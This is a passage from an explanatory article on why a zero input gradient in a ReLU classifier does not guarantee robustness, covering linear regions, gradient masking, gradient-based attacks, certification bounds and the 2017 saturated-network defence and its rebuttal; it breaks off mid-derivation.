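# Why a zero gradient in a ReLU network does not guarantee a stable neighbourhood of classification

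## What a ReLU network is and what its gradient tells an attacker

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and assigns it to one of several classes. Many of these networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases. Its input gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each input number changes, depends only on the piece the input lies on. The gradient can therefore be zero at an input even when there is a crease a short distance away with a different class just beyond it.

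This geometry matters because researchers rely heavily on gradients. The standard attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, several measures of robustness divide by it, and some training methods try to shrink it. A network with little or no gradient does well on all three, whether or not its decisions are stable.

### From an input to a decision

For K classes, the network returns K raw scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest logit. To produce probabilities, a final softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which preserves the ranking. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the next-largest logit. Logits of 5, 3 and −1 give a margin of 2, and the decision changes when a change to the input reduces the margin to zero.

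Between the input and the logits lie layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and (except in the last layer) applies the ReLU, max(0, t), to every result. For a network with one hidden layer the formula is

f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The max is the only thing in it that bends. Suppose the on/off state of every unit stays fixed, and let S be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by S now does the same job as the max, so

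f(x) = W₂S(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂SW₁)x + (W₂Sb₁ + b₂)

This is one matrix times the input, plus a constant. The gradient of each logit is a row of the matrix W₂SW₁, which does not contain x, so the gradient is the same for all inputs with the same on/off pattern.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and an output equal to twice the first unit minus the second. At (1, 0.5) both units are on, so the output is x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and the gradient is (1, −3). At (0.5, 0.2) the second unit is off, so the output is 2x₁ − 2x₂ and the gradient is (2, −2). These two pieces meet at a crease, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Both formulas give the same value on that line, so the output is continuous there, but the gradient jumps. Exactly on a crease the gradient is undefined, and software uses the gradient from one side by convention. This hardly ever matters, because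 creases have no volume.

The same construction works with more layers. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) puts a switch matrix after every hidden layer and multiplies the whole chain out, which again gives one matrix and one constant. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, which requires the unit's input to stay positive or to stay negative. The network inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities form a polytope, a body with flat faces, called the linear region of x. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extends the construction to the layers of practical image classifiers. Convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and batch normalisation (once training is over) are already linear operations plus constants,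 so they add no creases. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of numbers, does add creases. The choice of largest entry acts as a further switch, and the region ends where a different entry becomes the largest.

Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) note in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* that the number of these regions can be exponential in the number of the network's parameters. They distinguish regions with one on/off pattern from regions with one linear formula, because neighbouring patterns sometimes share a formula. Here, "linear region" means a region with one on/off pattern. Every ReLU network computes a continuous function with finitely many linear pieces, and a deep enough ReLU network can compute any such function. A ReLU network can therefore be constant in one region and drop steeply in the next.

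### Measuring a small change

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier's decision changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, by adjusting each pixel's value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

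Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change to an input. The ℓ2 norm is the change's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. For the change (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ2 norm is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

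Each norm used to measure input changes has a dual norm that measures gradients. If the output is linear with gradient g, a change δ moves it by g·δ, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The dual norm of g is the largest value this sum can reach when δ has norm 1. For ℓ2 changes, the δ that increases the output most points along g, so the dual of ℓ2 is also ℓ2. For ℓ∞ changes, it moves every coordinate by the full amount in the direction that increases the output, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries of g, known as the ℓ1 norm. With g = (3, −4), a change of ℓ2 norm 0.1 can move the output by up to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and a change of ℓ∞ norm 0.1 can move it by up to 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.

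The more inputs a network has, the more its output can shift when each input changes slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect. A 28-by-28 picture has 784 pixels. If the slopes have an average size of 0.1 and no pixel may move by more than 0.1, each pixel can shift the output by 0.01 on average, and all 784 together can shift it by 7.84.

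### Attacks that follow the gradient

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker chooses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class; the usual choice is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to that class. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients for training, then supplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attack reduces each entry of that gradient to its sign, multiplies by ε, and adds the result to the input:

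x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

If the loss were linear, no change within the ℓ∞ limit would raise it more than the FGSM step. FGSM also finds the worst change within that limit for logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 (on pixels that run from 0 to 1) raised the error to 99%. At the same ε, FGSM produced 89.4% error in a maxout network. Maxout networks are closely related to ReLU networks, and each maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

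FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a slope of 10⁻³⁰ produces the same step as a slope of 10. Shrinking the gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless the gradient becomes exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack then returns the original input (x′ = x). The classifier still labels it correctly, and the evaluation counts this as a success for the defence.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the procedure runs as follows:

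1. Start at the input, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point.
3. Move a small distance along its sign.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, project it back. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value.
5. Repeat from step 2, and perhaps start the whole run again from other random points.

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so unlike FGSM it can change direction after crossing a crease. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only loss gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points of much higher loss might exist. Where the gradient is exactly zero, PGD does not move. A random start helps if it lands on a sloping piece.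 If it lands on the same flat piece, every later step also has length zero, and further restarts on that piece do not help.

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. The measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack may find errors that this one missed.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks, without any defence, to tell filled bubbles on ballot papers from blank ones. In one of them, a ResNet-20, the loss gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles they tried. A stronger variant of PGD, using the cross-entropy loss, left robust accuracy at 100% for every budget up to 255/255. That score cannot have reflected real robustness, because a budget of 255/255 lets an attacker replace the image with any other.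 When they replaced the cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, robust accuracy fell to 50% at a budget of 64/255 and to zero at 255/255.

Here the limits of floating-point arithmetic, not the ReLUs, made the loss gradient zero. With two classes and a correct decision, the cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Its gradient is the negative of the margin's gradient, multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m). For one mark that Mahmood and colleagues worked through by hand, the logits were 49.218 and −48.582. The margin is then about 98 and the multiplier about 10⁻⁴³, which is less than the smallest normal number in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, and the computed loss gradient was zero. For a similar mark with logits near 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient was nonzero.

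So a zero gradient can have two causes. The margin may have a nonzero slope that the loss multiplies by a factor too small to store, in which case changing the loss fixes the attack. Or the margin itself may be flat at that input, in which case no loss computed from the same logits will give the attacker a direction.

### Why a small gradient looks like safety

There is a respectable argument for preferring small gradients. Let m be the margin at x and g the gradient of that margin. To first order, a change δ turns the margin into m + g·δ. The worst that a change of a given size can do is to lower the margin by that size times the dual norm of g, a consequence of Hölder's inequality. The decision should therefore hold out to a distance of about

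m / (dual norm of g)

With several rival classes, the estimate is the smallest of the radii calculated for each class. For a margin m = 2 and gradient g = (3, −4), the estimate is 2/5 = 0.4 in the ℓ2 norm and 2/7 ≈ 0.29 in the ℓ∞ norm. If the gradient were ten times smaller and the margin unchanged, both radii would be ten times larger. The formula is exact for a linear classifier. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein use it to define d_D, which may be called the linear decision distance. This is how far away the decision boundary would be if the network had the same gradient everywhere as it has at the input. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) builds a training loss on the same linearised distance, so that training pushes the estimated boundary away from each example.

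The argument depends on local linearity, meaning that the first-order approximation must stay accurate over the whole budget, not just at x. Inside one linear region the approximation is exact. Over a realistic budget it usually is not, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that inputs and their FGSM examples lie in different regions, with more creases along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Yet FGSM works well on ordinary networks, which suggests that many of those creases are shallow and the function stays close to linear. That success does not show whether the function stays close to linear in networks trained to have small gradients or to resist FGSM.

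*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives a sound version of the argument. It divides the margin by the largest dual norm of the gradient difference anywhere in a ball around x, rather than by the norm at x alone, and its guarantee holds only within that ball. The proof writes the change in the margin as the sum of slopes along the path from x to x + δ, so the margin can still change sharply if the slope is zero at x but steep later on the path. The theorem assumes smooth outputs, so for networks the paper uses a smooth approximation of the ReLU. A Lipschitz constant, which bounds the rate of change over the whole input space, gives a guarantee of the same form, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents it as a standard route to certified robustness.

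Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large areas, with sharp transitions between the classes. Its gradient would therefore be close to zero near a typical input. This makes it easy to mistake a zero gradient for a guarantee of a stable neighbourhood, but you cannot tell from the gradient at one point how wide the flat area is.

### Gradient masking

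*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), which appeared at a security conference in 2017, introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its simplest example replaces a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no useful gradients. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attacker can no longer find them in the usual way, by following the gradient.

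Papernot and colleagues' attack does not need the target's gradients. The attacker sees only the labels that the target assigns, trains a substitute network on them, runs FGSM on the substitute, and submits the results to the target. A digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples. They also tested the attack on networks they had trained on FGSM examples. After training at ε = 0.15, a direct FGSM attack at ε = 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples from the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. An attacker with less information should not do better unless the target's own gradients point the wrong way. After training at ε = 0.3, examples from the substitute succeeded only 1.31% of the time. Papernot and colleagues conclude that robustness to infinitesimal changes is a form of gradient masking and that defenders should aim for robustness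 to finite changes. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a survey from the same year, judged that the substitute attack would probably work on any defence that masks gradients.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) uses "gradient masking" a little more broadly than earlier work, to mean any condition in which a network's gradients do not help to find its adversarial examples, whether or not the designer intended it. Gomes describes a robust network as one whose decision boundary is far from the input, whereas masking changes only the gradient's direction and leaves the boundary where it was.

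When the gradient g is zero at an input x, the first-order formula divides a positive margin by zero and gives an infinite safe radius. FGSM and PGD, if started at x, both return x. What does a zero gradient imply about the neighbourhood of x?

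## A small network with zero gradient and a nearby change of class

A zero gradient at an input x does not guarantee that a ReLU network's decision holds to any particular distance from x. It means that the margin is constant across the linear region around x, so some neighbourhood of x is stable. But every input with a positive margin has a stable neighbourhood, whatever its gradient, because the margin is continuous and so stays positive close to the input. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show that the gradient does not determine the size of this neighbourhood.

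### The network

Suppose a network has two classes, A and B. The logit of B is always 0, and the logit of A is

m(x) = 1 − 20·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 20·max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 0.4)

The network predicts A when m is positive and B when m is negative. At the input x = (0.4, 0.5), the first hidden unit receives 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.1 and the second receives 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.3. Both units are off, so m = 1 and the gradient is (0, 0).

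The first unit switches on when x₁ + x₂ rises by 0.1. The smallest change in the ℓ∞ norm that does this is raising both inputs by 0.05, to (0.45, 0.55). The second unit switches on when x₂ − x₁ rises by 0.3, which requires lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.15 each. The nearest edge of the linear region is therefore 0.05 away.

Beyond that edge, each 0.01 added to both inputs raises the first unit's output by 0.02 and lowers the margin by 0.4. The margin reaches zero 0.025 past the edge, at (0.475, 0.575), so the class changes at a distance of 0.075. No other route is shorter, because a change of 0.075 can raise x₂ − x₁ by at most 0.15, which is half of what the second unit needs.

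The slope of 20 was an arbitrary choice. With a slope of k, the distance to the change of class is

0.05 + 1/(2k)

This is 0.055 for k = 100 and 0.0505 for k = 1,000. As k grows, the change of class moves towards the edge of the region without ever reaching it. If the first unit's threshold is 0.902 instead of 1, the edge is only 0.001 from x, and with k = 1,000 the class changes at 0.0015. All of these networks have a margin of 1 and a gradient of zero at x, so no formula that uses only those two values can give a safe radius.

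### What the attacks do at x

Let the budget be ε = 0.08. The attacker can then move to (0.48, 0.58), where the first unit's output is 0.06 and the margin is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The network predicts B there, so this point is an adversarial example within the budget.

FGSM does not find the nearby change of class. At m = 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about −0.27 times the margin's gradient, which is zero. The loss gradient is therefore zero without any rounding, unlike in the ballot networks. FGSM returns x whatever the budget, and PGD started at x never moves.

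The same problem can occur when the gradient is small but not zero. Adding 0.001·(x₁ + x₂) to the margin makes the gradient at x equal to (0.001, 0.001), which gives a first-order estimate of about 500 for the safe radius. Both attacks now move, but they lower both inputs because the margin falls in that direction at x. They end at (0.32, 0.42), farther from the crease than where they started, and the network still predicts A. The adversarial example is in the opposite direction, still about 0.075 from x.

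### Random starts

PGD with a random start succeeds on this network if it starts on the sloping piece. The starting point is uniform over a square with sides of 0.16, centred on x. The second unit is off throughout the square, and the first is on only where the two changes add up to more than 0.1. That region is a triangle in one corner of the square, with two sides of 0.06. The triangle's area is 0.0018 and the square's is 0.0256, so the chance of starting on the sloping piece is about 7%.

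PGD succeeds if it starts in the triangle, because the loss gradient there points towards larger x₁ and x₂ and the steps lead to the corner at (0.48, 0.58). If it starts anywhere else in the square, it gets stuck. Ten independent restarts find the adversarial example with a probability of about 52%, and fifty with a probability of about 97%, so restarts work fairly well in two dimensions.

With many inputs they are not. We can replace the first unit with one that sums 100 inputs, and drop the second unit. In the small network, the sum had to rise by 0.1 out of a possible 0.16, or 62.5% of the largest change the budget allows. The largest possible rise is now 100ε, so if we keep the same fraction, the new unit switches on when the sum has risen by 62.5ε.

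Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a random start does this. In the form that Weisstein gives in *Hoeffding Inequality*, it concerns a sum of n independent random variables, the i-th of which always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. The chance that the sum exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most

exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

Each input's random change averages zero and lies between −ε and ε, a range of 2ε, so the sum in the denominator is 100 × 4ε² = 400ε². With t = 62.5ε, the numerator is 2 × 3,906.25ε² = 7,812.5ε². The ε² cancels, and the bound is exp(−19.53), or about 3.3 in a billion.

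The true chance is much smaller than this bound, because 62.5ε is almost 11 standard deviations of the sum. The bound is also loose in two dimensions, where it gives 68% and the true chance is 7%. For n inputs the bound is exp(−0.195n), so each added input shrinks it by a constant factor. It also holds for other ways of choosing the start, such as moving each input by +ε or −ε at random, provided that the changes are independent and average zero.

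Even the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues used would have at most a 0.03% chance of including a useful start against this unit. Yet the change of class is closer than before. With ε = 0.08 and a slope of 20, raising all 100 inputs by 0.0505 is enough to change the class, and an attacker who reads the weights can see this immediately.

This network is an extreme case. A trained network has thousands of hidden units, and a random step is likely to switch some of them, so PGD will often find a slope to follow, though that slope may not lead to the nearest error. The calculation shows only that a failed search from random starts is weak evidence of stability when the piece containing the error occupies a corner of the perturbation budget.

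Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, designed an attack that picks random points near x and, in each point's linear region, solves for the nearest change of class. This is tractable because the network is linear there, so the problem is a quadratic programme for ℓ2 and a linear one for ℓ∞. They note that a region may contain no change of class, which is the case at (0.4, 0.5). They also note that random points favour regions of large volume. They count this as an advantage because the search then covers more of the input space, but it makes the corner piece of the 100-input network just as hard for their attack to hit.

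Croce and Hein compared their attack with an exact solver on two small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their attack found the smallest possible adversarial change for all 50 images. Carlini and Wagner's attack, a strong gradient-based method, needed changes up to 45% larger than the smallest one on each network. Neither network had a defence, so even where gradients are useful, a gradient attack can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest change of class.

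Researchers still infer robustness from attacks of this kind. In the draft *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic. ReLU networks resisted attack better than networks using two smooth alternatives, tanh and ELU, and the researchers recommend ReLU as part of a recipe for inherent robustness. All three attacks they compared (FGSM, PGD and an iterated form of FGSM) follow the loss gradient. They describe such attacks as a theoretical worst case, but these attacks are not the worst case for the network above. Tanh and ELU always have some slope, at least before rounding, while a ReLU that is off has none. A lower attack success rate could therefore mean that errors are farther away, or that the attacks more often met a zero gradient. An attack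 that does not use input gradients could help distinguish between these explanations.

### The region theorem

The linear region containing x can supply a safe radius when the gradient can't. Croce and colleagues give a theorem that combines two distances. The linear decision distance d_D is the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient, and the region distance d_B is the distance from x to the nearest boundary of its linear region.

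To compute d_B, take one hidden unit at a time. Inside the region, the number that the unit receives is a linear function of the network's input, w·x + b, even if the unit is many layers deep. A change δ shifts this number by w·δ, which is at most the size of δ times the dual norm of w. So the unit can't switch until the change has a size of at least

|w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

and a change of exactly that size, in the best direction, brings the unit to its threshold. The smallest of these values over all hidden units is d_B. In the worked network the two values are 0.1/2 = 0.05 and 0.3/2 = 0.15, so d_B = 0.05.

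The theorem has two cases. If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is the exact distance from x to the decision boundary. If d_D > d_B, the theorem guarantees only that the decision holds out to d_B. The proof takes a few steps:

1. A change smaller than d_B switches no unit, so the ball of radius d_B around x lies within one linear region.
2. Within that ball the network equals a single linear classifier, the one with the slope found at x.
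3. For a linear classifier the first-order formula is exact. Its decision changes at a distance of d_D and nowhere nearer.
4. If d_D ≤ d_B, the point where the linear classifier changes its decision lies in the ball, where the network and the linear classifier agree. The network's decision changes there too, and nowhere nearer.
5. If d_D > d_B, the linear classifier keeps its decision throughout the ball, and so does the network. Outside the ball the two may differ, so the true boundary may be nearer than d_D or farther away.

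The worked network contains both cases. At (0.5, 0.54) the first unit is on with an output of 0.04, the margin is 0.2 and the gradient is (−20, −20), with a dual norm of 40. This gives d_D = 0.2/40 = 0.005 and d_B = 0.04/2 = 0.02. The first case applies, and the class changes at exactly 0.005, so the formula is correct at this steep, vulnerable input. At (0.4, 0.5) the gradient is zero, so d_D is infinite and the second case applies. The same is true wherever the gradient of the margin is zero, which leaves only d_B.

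For the worked network, information from inside the region alone cannot give a better lower bound than d_B on the distance to a change of class. The true distance is 0.075, but it approaches 0.05 as the slope outside the region rises, and that slope cannot be determined from inside the region.

Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, state the same guarantee for the ℓ2 norm. They call the smaller of the two distances the simplex certificate.

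In ordinary networks the first case is rare. Croce and colleagues counted how many test inputs satisfied d_D ≤ d_B in nine normally trained networks, using the ℓ2 norm. The highest share was 1.12%, in a network with one hidden layer that classified German traffic signs. The other eight networks had 0.37% or less, and the three convolutional networks among them had none. The first-order estimate may still have been close for many of the remaining inputs, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

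One way to check stability beyond d_B is to examine the neighbouring regions too. In the worked network this takes one extra step, because the formula on the other side of the crease gives the exact answer of 0.075. A large network can have too many regions to examine. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network's prediction is stable within a given distance is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recall in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified robustness. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time.

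### Bounds on the slope over a whole ball

A cheaper way to look past the region is the bound of Hein and Andriushchenko. Let G(R) be the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball of radius R around x, taking the worst rival if there are several. The decision can't change within a distance of

min( m / G(R), R )

Any R gives a valid guarantee, so one may choose the R that gives the largest.

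In the worked network, the gradient is zero throughout the ball when R is at most 0.05, so m/G(R) is infinite and the guarantee is R. When R is above 0.05, the ball includes part of the steep piece, so G(R) jumps to 40 and the guarantee falls to 1/40 = 0.025. The best choice is R = 0.05, which gives the same radius as d_B. A larger ball gives a smaller guarantee because the formula applies the steepest slope to the entire path, including the first 0.05, where the margin does not fall. Using the actual slope on each piece gives the true distance, 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075.

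The theorem does not cover this network because it assumes that every logit is continuously differentiable, meaning that its gradient exists everywhere and varies without jumps. At the crease, the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (−20, −20). The proof adds up gradients along a path, and these do not exist on a path that runs along a crease. Hein and Andriushchenko use a smooth substitute, log(1 + e^(αt))/α, which approaches max(0, t) as α grows. With α = 100, the substitute changes the gradient at (0.4, 0.5) from zero to about −0.0009 in each coordinate. Since FGSM uses only the sign, a single step at ε = 0.08 then reaches the adversarial example.

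Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remove the smoothness condition. Their argument needs only a Lipschitz constant L for the margin, a number such that a change of size r never moves the margin by more than L·r. Then

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L·(size of δ)

and the right-hand side stays positive while the size of δ is below m(x)/L. To find L for a ReLU network, Weng and colleagues use the slope in the direction of travel in place of the gradient. This slope exists even on a crease. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the margin falls at a rate of 40 per unit of ℓ∞ distance towards (1, 1), and at a rate of 0 in the opposite direction. A straight path crosses finitely many creases. Between them the margin changes at a rate of at most L, and adding up the pieces gives the bound for the whole path. The ball bound therefore holds for ReLU networks, with G(R)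 taken as the steepest such slope in the ball.

Brau and colleagues describe the simplest version, which uses one constant for the entire input space. The steepest slope anywhere in the worked network is 40, so this version guarantees that the class is stable within 0.025 of x. Finding the steepest slope of a large network is hard, so a common shortcut is to multiply the constants of the separate layers. In the worked network, a change of size r in the input can change what each first-layer unit receives by 2r, the ReLUs don't amplify that change, and the output layer multiplies it by up to 40. The product is 80, which reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.0125. This is too cautious because x₁ + x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both rise by 2r at once, as the shortcut assumes they can.

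| Method | ℓ∞ radius at (0.4, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate from the gradient at x (d_D) | infinite |
| True distance to the change of class | 0.075 |
| Region distance (d_B) | 0.05 |
| Ball bound with the best R | 0.05 |
| Margin divided by the steepest slope anywhere (40) | 0.025 |
| Margin divided by the product of layer constants (80) | 0.0125 |

### A steep gradient with a stable decision

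The converse fails too: a stable decision does not imply a small gradient. A steep piece may be too narrow to use up the margin. Consider

m(x) = 1 − 20·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.89) + 20·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.91)

At (0.4, 0.5) the first unit is on with an output of 0.01 and the second is off. The margin is 0.8 and the gradient is (−20, −20), as steep as on the dangerous piece of the earlier network. The first-order estimate predicts a change of class at a distance of 0.8/40 = 0.02. But once x₁ + x₂ reaches 0.91, the second unit switches on and cancels any further increase in the first, so the margin stays at 0.6. It never reaches zero, so the network predicts A for every input. A slope a thousand times steeper over a strip a thousand times narrower would produce the same total drop in the margin.

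The Lipschitz bound guarantees a radius of only 0.02 here, even though the decision never changes. The bound is this small because one narrow strip determines the constant for the whole input space. Hein and Andriushchenko prefer a local bound for this reason, and in their experiments the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

The size of the gradient also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies the gradient by 1,000 and changes no decision. Dividing the margin by the gradient removes this dependence, so d_D is a better measure than the gradient alone, but it relies on local linearity. Brau and colleagues discuss classifiers whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary. The margin of such a classifier is the exact safe radius, and its gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 1 at almost every input, however far the boundary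 is. A nearly flat classifier could have the same decision boundary, and so the same robustness, with a gradient close to zero at most inputs.

### When a zero gradient is enough

A zero gradient at x does guarantee stability over the budget ε when the linear region of x contains the whole ball of radius ε (d_B ≥ ε), because the margin is then constant throughout the ball. In the worked network, this holds for every budget up to 0.05. At exactly 0.05 the ball touches the crease, but the margin there is still 1 because it is continuous.

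The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the first unit of the worked network had an output weight of 0 instead of −20, crossing its crease would not change the output. d_B would still be 0.05, but the nearest change of class, caused by the second unit, would be at 0.175. The more general requirement is that the gradient be zero in every region the ball meets.

Checking d_B takes little computation. According to Croce and colleagues, a forward pass with a small overhead yields the linear function for every hidden unit. For the input x = (0.4, 0.5), d_B depends on the −0.1 that the first unit receives. The ReLU replaces this value with 0, and the gradient at x would be the same if the unit received −0.001 or −1,000.

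Normally trained networks have small linear regions, so d_B is usually too small to be a useful guarantee, although some training methods enlarge it. Even a large d_B guarantees only stability. If the network misclassifies x, the same proof shows that it misclassifies every input in the ball.

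## Saturated networks: a 2017 defence whose gradients rounded to zero

The network in the previous section had a zero gradient because its margin was flat at the input. A loss can also have a zero gradient where the margin slopes, as happened with the ballot papers. This probably explains the success of a defence published in 2017, which trained networks to be as flat as possible.

### Pushing units into their flat ranges

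In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) started from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which is that a sum over many inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little. Neurons in the brain mostly don't compute such sums. Their inputs arrive on branching dendrites, where ion channels act like switches and only about 10 to 100 inputs add linearly. Many parts of a dendrite are far below or above their threshold, so a small change in the input has little effect there.

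Nayebi and Ganguli wanted the same condition in artificial networks. A unit is saturated when its output hardly changes as its input changes. A sigmoid unit, whose output rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, saturates at both ends, while a ReLU saturates only when it is off.

Nayebi and Ganguli saturated the units by adding a penalty to the training loss, borrowed from work on autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input). The penalty is the sum, over all units, of the distance from the unit's input h to the nearest value at which its response is flat. A ReLU is flat for every h below zero, so the distance is max(0, h), which is the unit's output. They applied the penalty to every layer, including the logits, and gradually increased its weight during training.

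In tests on MNIST, an FGSM attack at ε = 0.25 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary three-layer ReLU network from 98.1% to 0.41%. The saturated version scored 95.24% on clean images and 94.59% under attack, compared with 91.04% under attack for a network trained on FGSM examples. A saturated convolutional network was 98.45% accurate under attack.

Stronger attacks also often failed on saturated networks. Nayebi and Ganguli tried to turn images of one digit into another by minimising the cross-entropy for the target digit. On ordinary networks, this usually worked within ten steps. On a saturated network, some attempts, such as turning a 3 into a 7, failed even after 30 million steps. L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates curvature, still failed in most cases after 1,000 steps. But all of these attacks followed the gradient of the cross-entropy, so a single fault in that gradient could have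 made them all fail.

Nayebi and Ganguli gave two explanations for the robustness. For one of them, they moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another and measured how fast the output probabilities changed. In saturated networks the probabilities stayed almost constant except for sharp changes where the class switched. They suggested that an attacker following gradients would have trouble crossing such flat regions. That may be so, but it concerns the difficulty of the search, not the distance to the nearest change of class.

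Their other explanation does concern distance. Take a linear classifier that separates two prototype images, w₁ and w₂, at right angles to each other. The smallest ℓ∞ change that moves w₁ into the other class is

(ℓ2 norm of w₁)² / (ℓ1 norm of w₂ − w₁)

The ℓ1 norm is small when a few weights are large and most are close to zero, as they were in the saturated networks. Prototypes drawn from those weights raised the ratio, relative to the typical size of an input, by up to 300%. This would be real robustness, at least in a linear classifier.

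### The reply

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained three-layer networks with the same penalty and got the same result from FGSM. They then changed how the attack computes its gradient, and the robustness disappeared:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under plain FGSM | Under FGSM with a stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
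| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero. The others were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network, small enough to be rounding errors. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned those images unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the rest.

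Brendel and Bethge made the attack work by lowering the gain of the sigmoids, which sets how steeply they rise. A modest reduction keeps the activations close to 0 or 1 but makes the gradient large enough to compute. They used this gradient for the FGSM step and then gave the altered image to the original network.

The saturation in the ReLU network was in the softmax, so they scaled down the logits, which are the output of the readout layer. Scaling all the logits by the same factor changes no decision, so the scaled network is exactly as robust as the original. Only the computed gradient of the loss is different.

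The 8.4% also limits how much of the apparent robustness could have come from inactive ReLUs. Where the logits themselves are flat, scaling them does not help FGSM, so a correctly classified image stays correctly classified. At most 8.4% of the test images can therefore have been both correctly classified and flat in this way. On the rest, the logits still had a gradient that FGSM could use.

The penalty may have helped to saturate the softmax. It discourages positive logits but does not limit negative ones, and the cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the true class's logit and the others widens.

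The rebuilt networks also had the pattern of weights that Nayebi and Ganguli had found, with a few large values and many near zero. These weights did not protect the networks, whatever their effect on a linear classifier.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not rule out differences in implementation or parameters. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect. The image kept changing during the 30-million-step attack, so the gradient cannot have been exactly zero throughout, which leaves some room for doubt about the numerical explanation. But a gradient made up of rounding errors would also change the image, without moving it towards the other class.

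### What 32-bit arithmetic does to the gradient

Suppose there are two classes and the true class leads by a logit gap of z. Let p be the softmax probability of the true class and q = 1 − p the rival's, which is very close to e^(−z) when z is large. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

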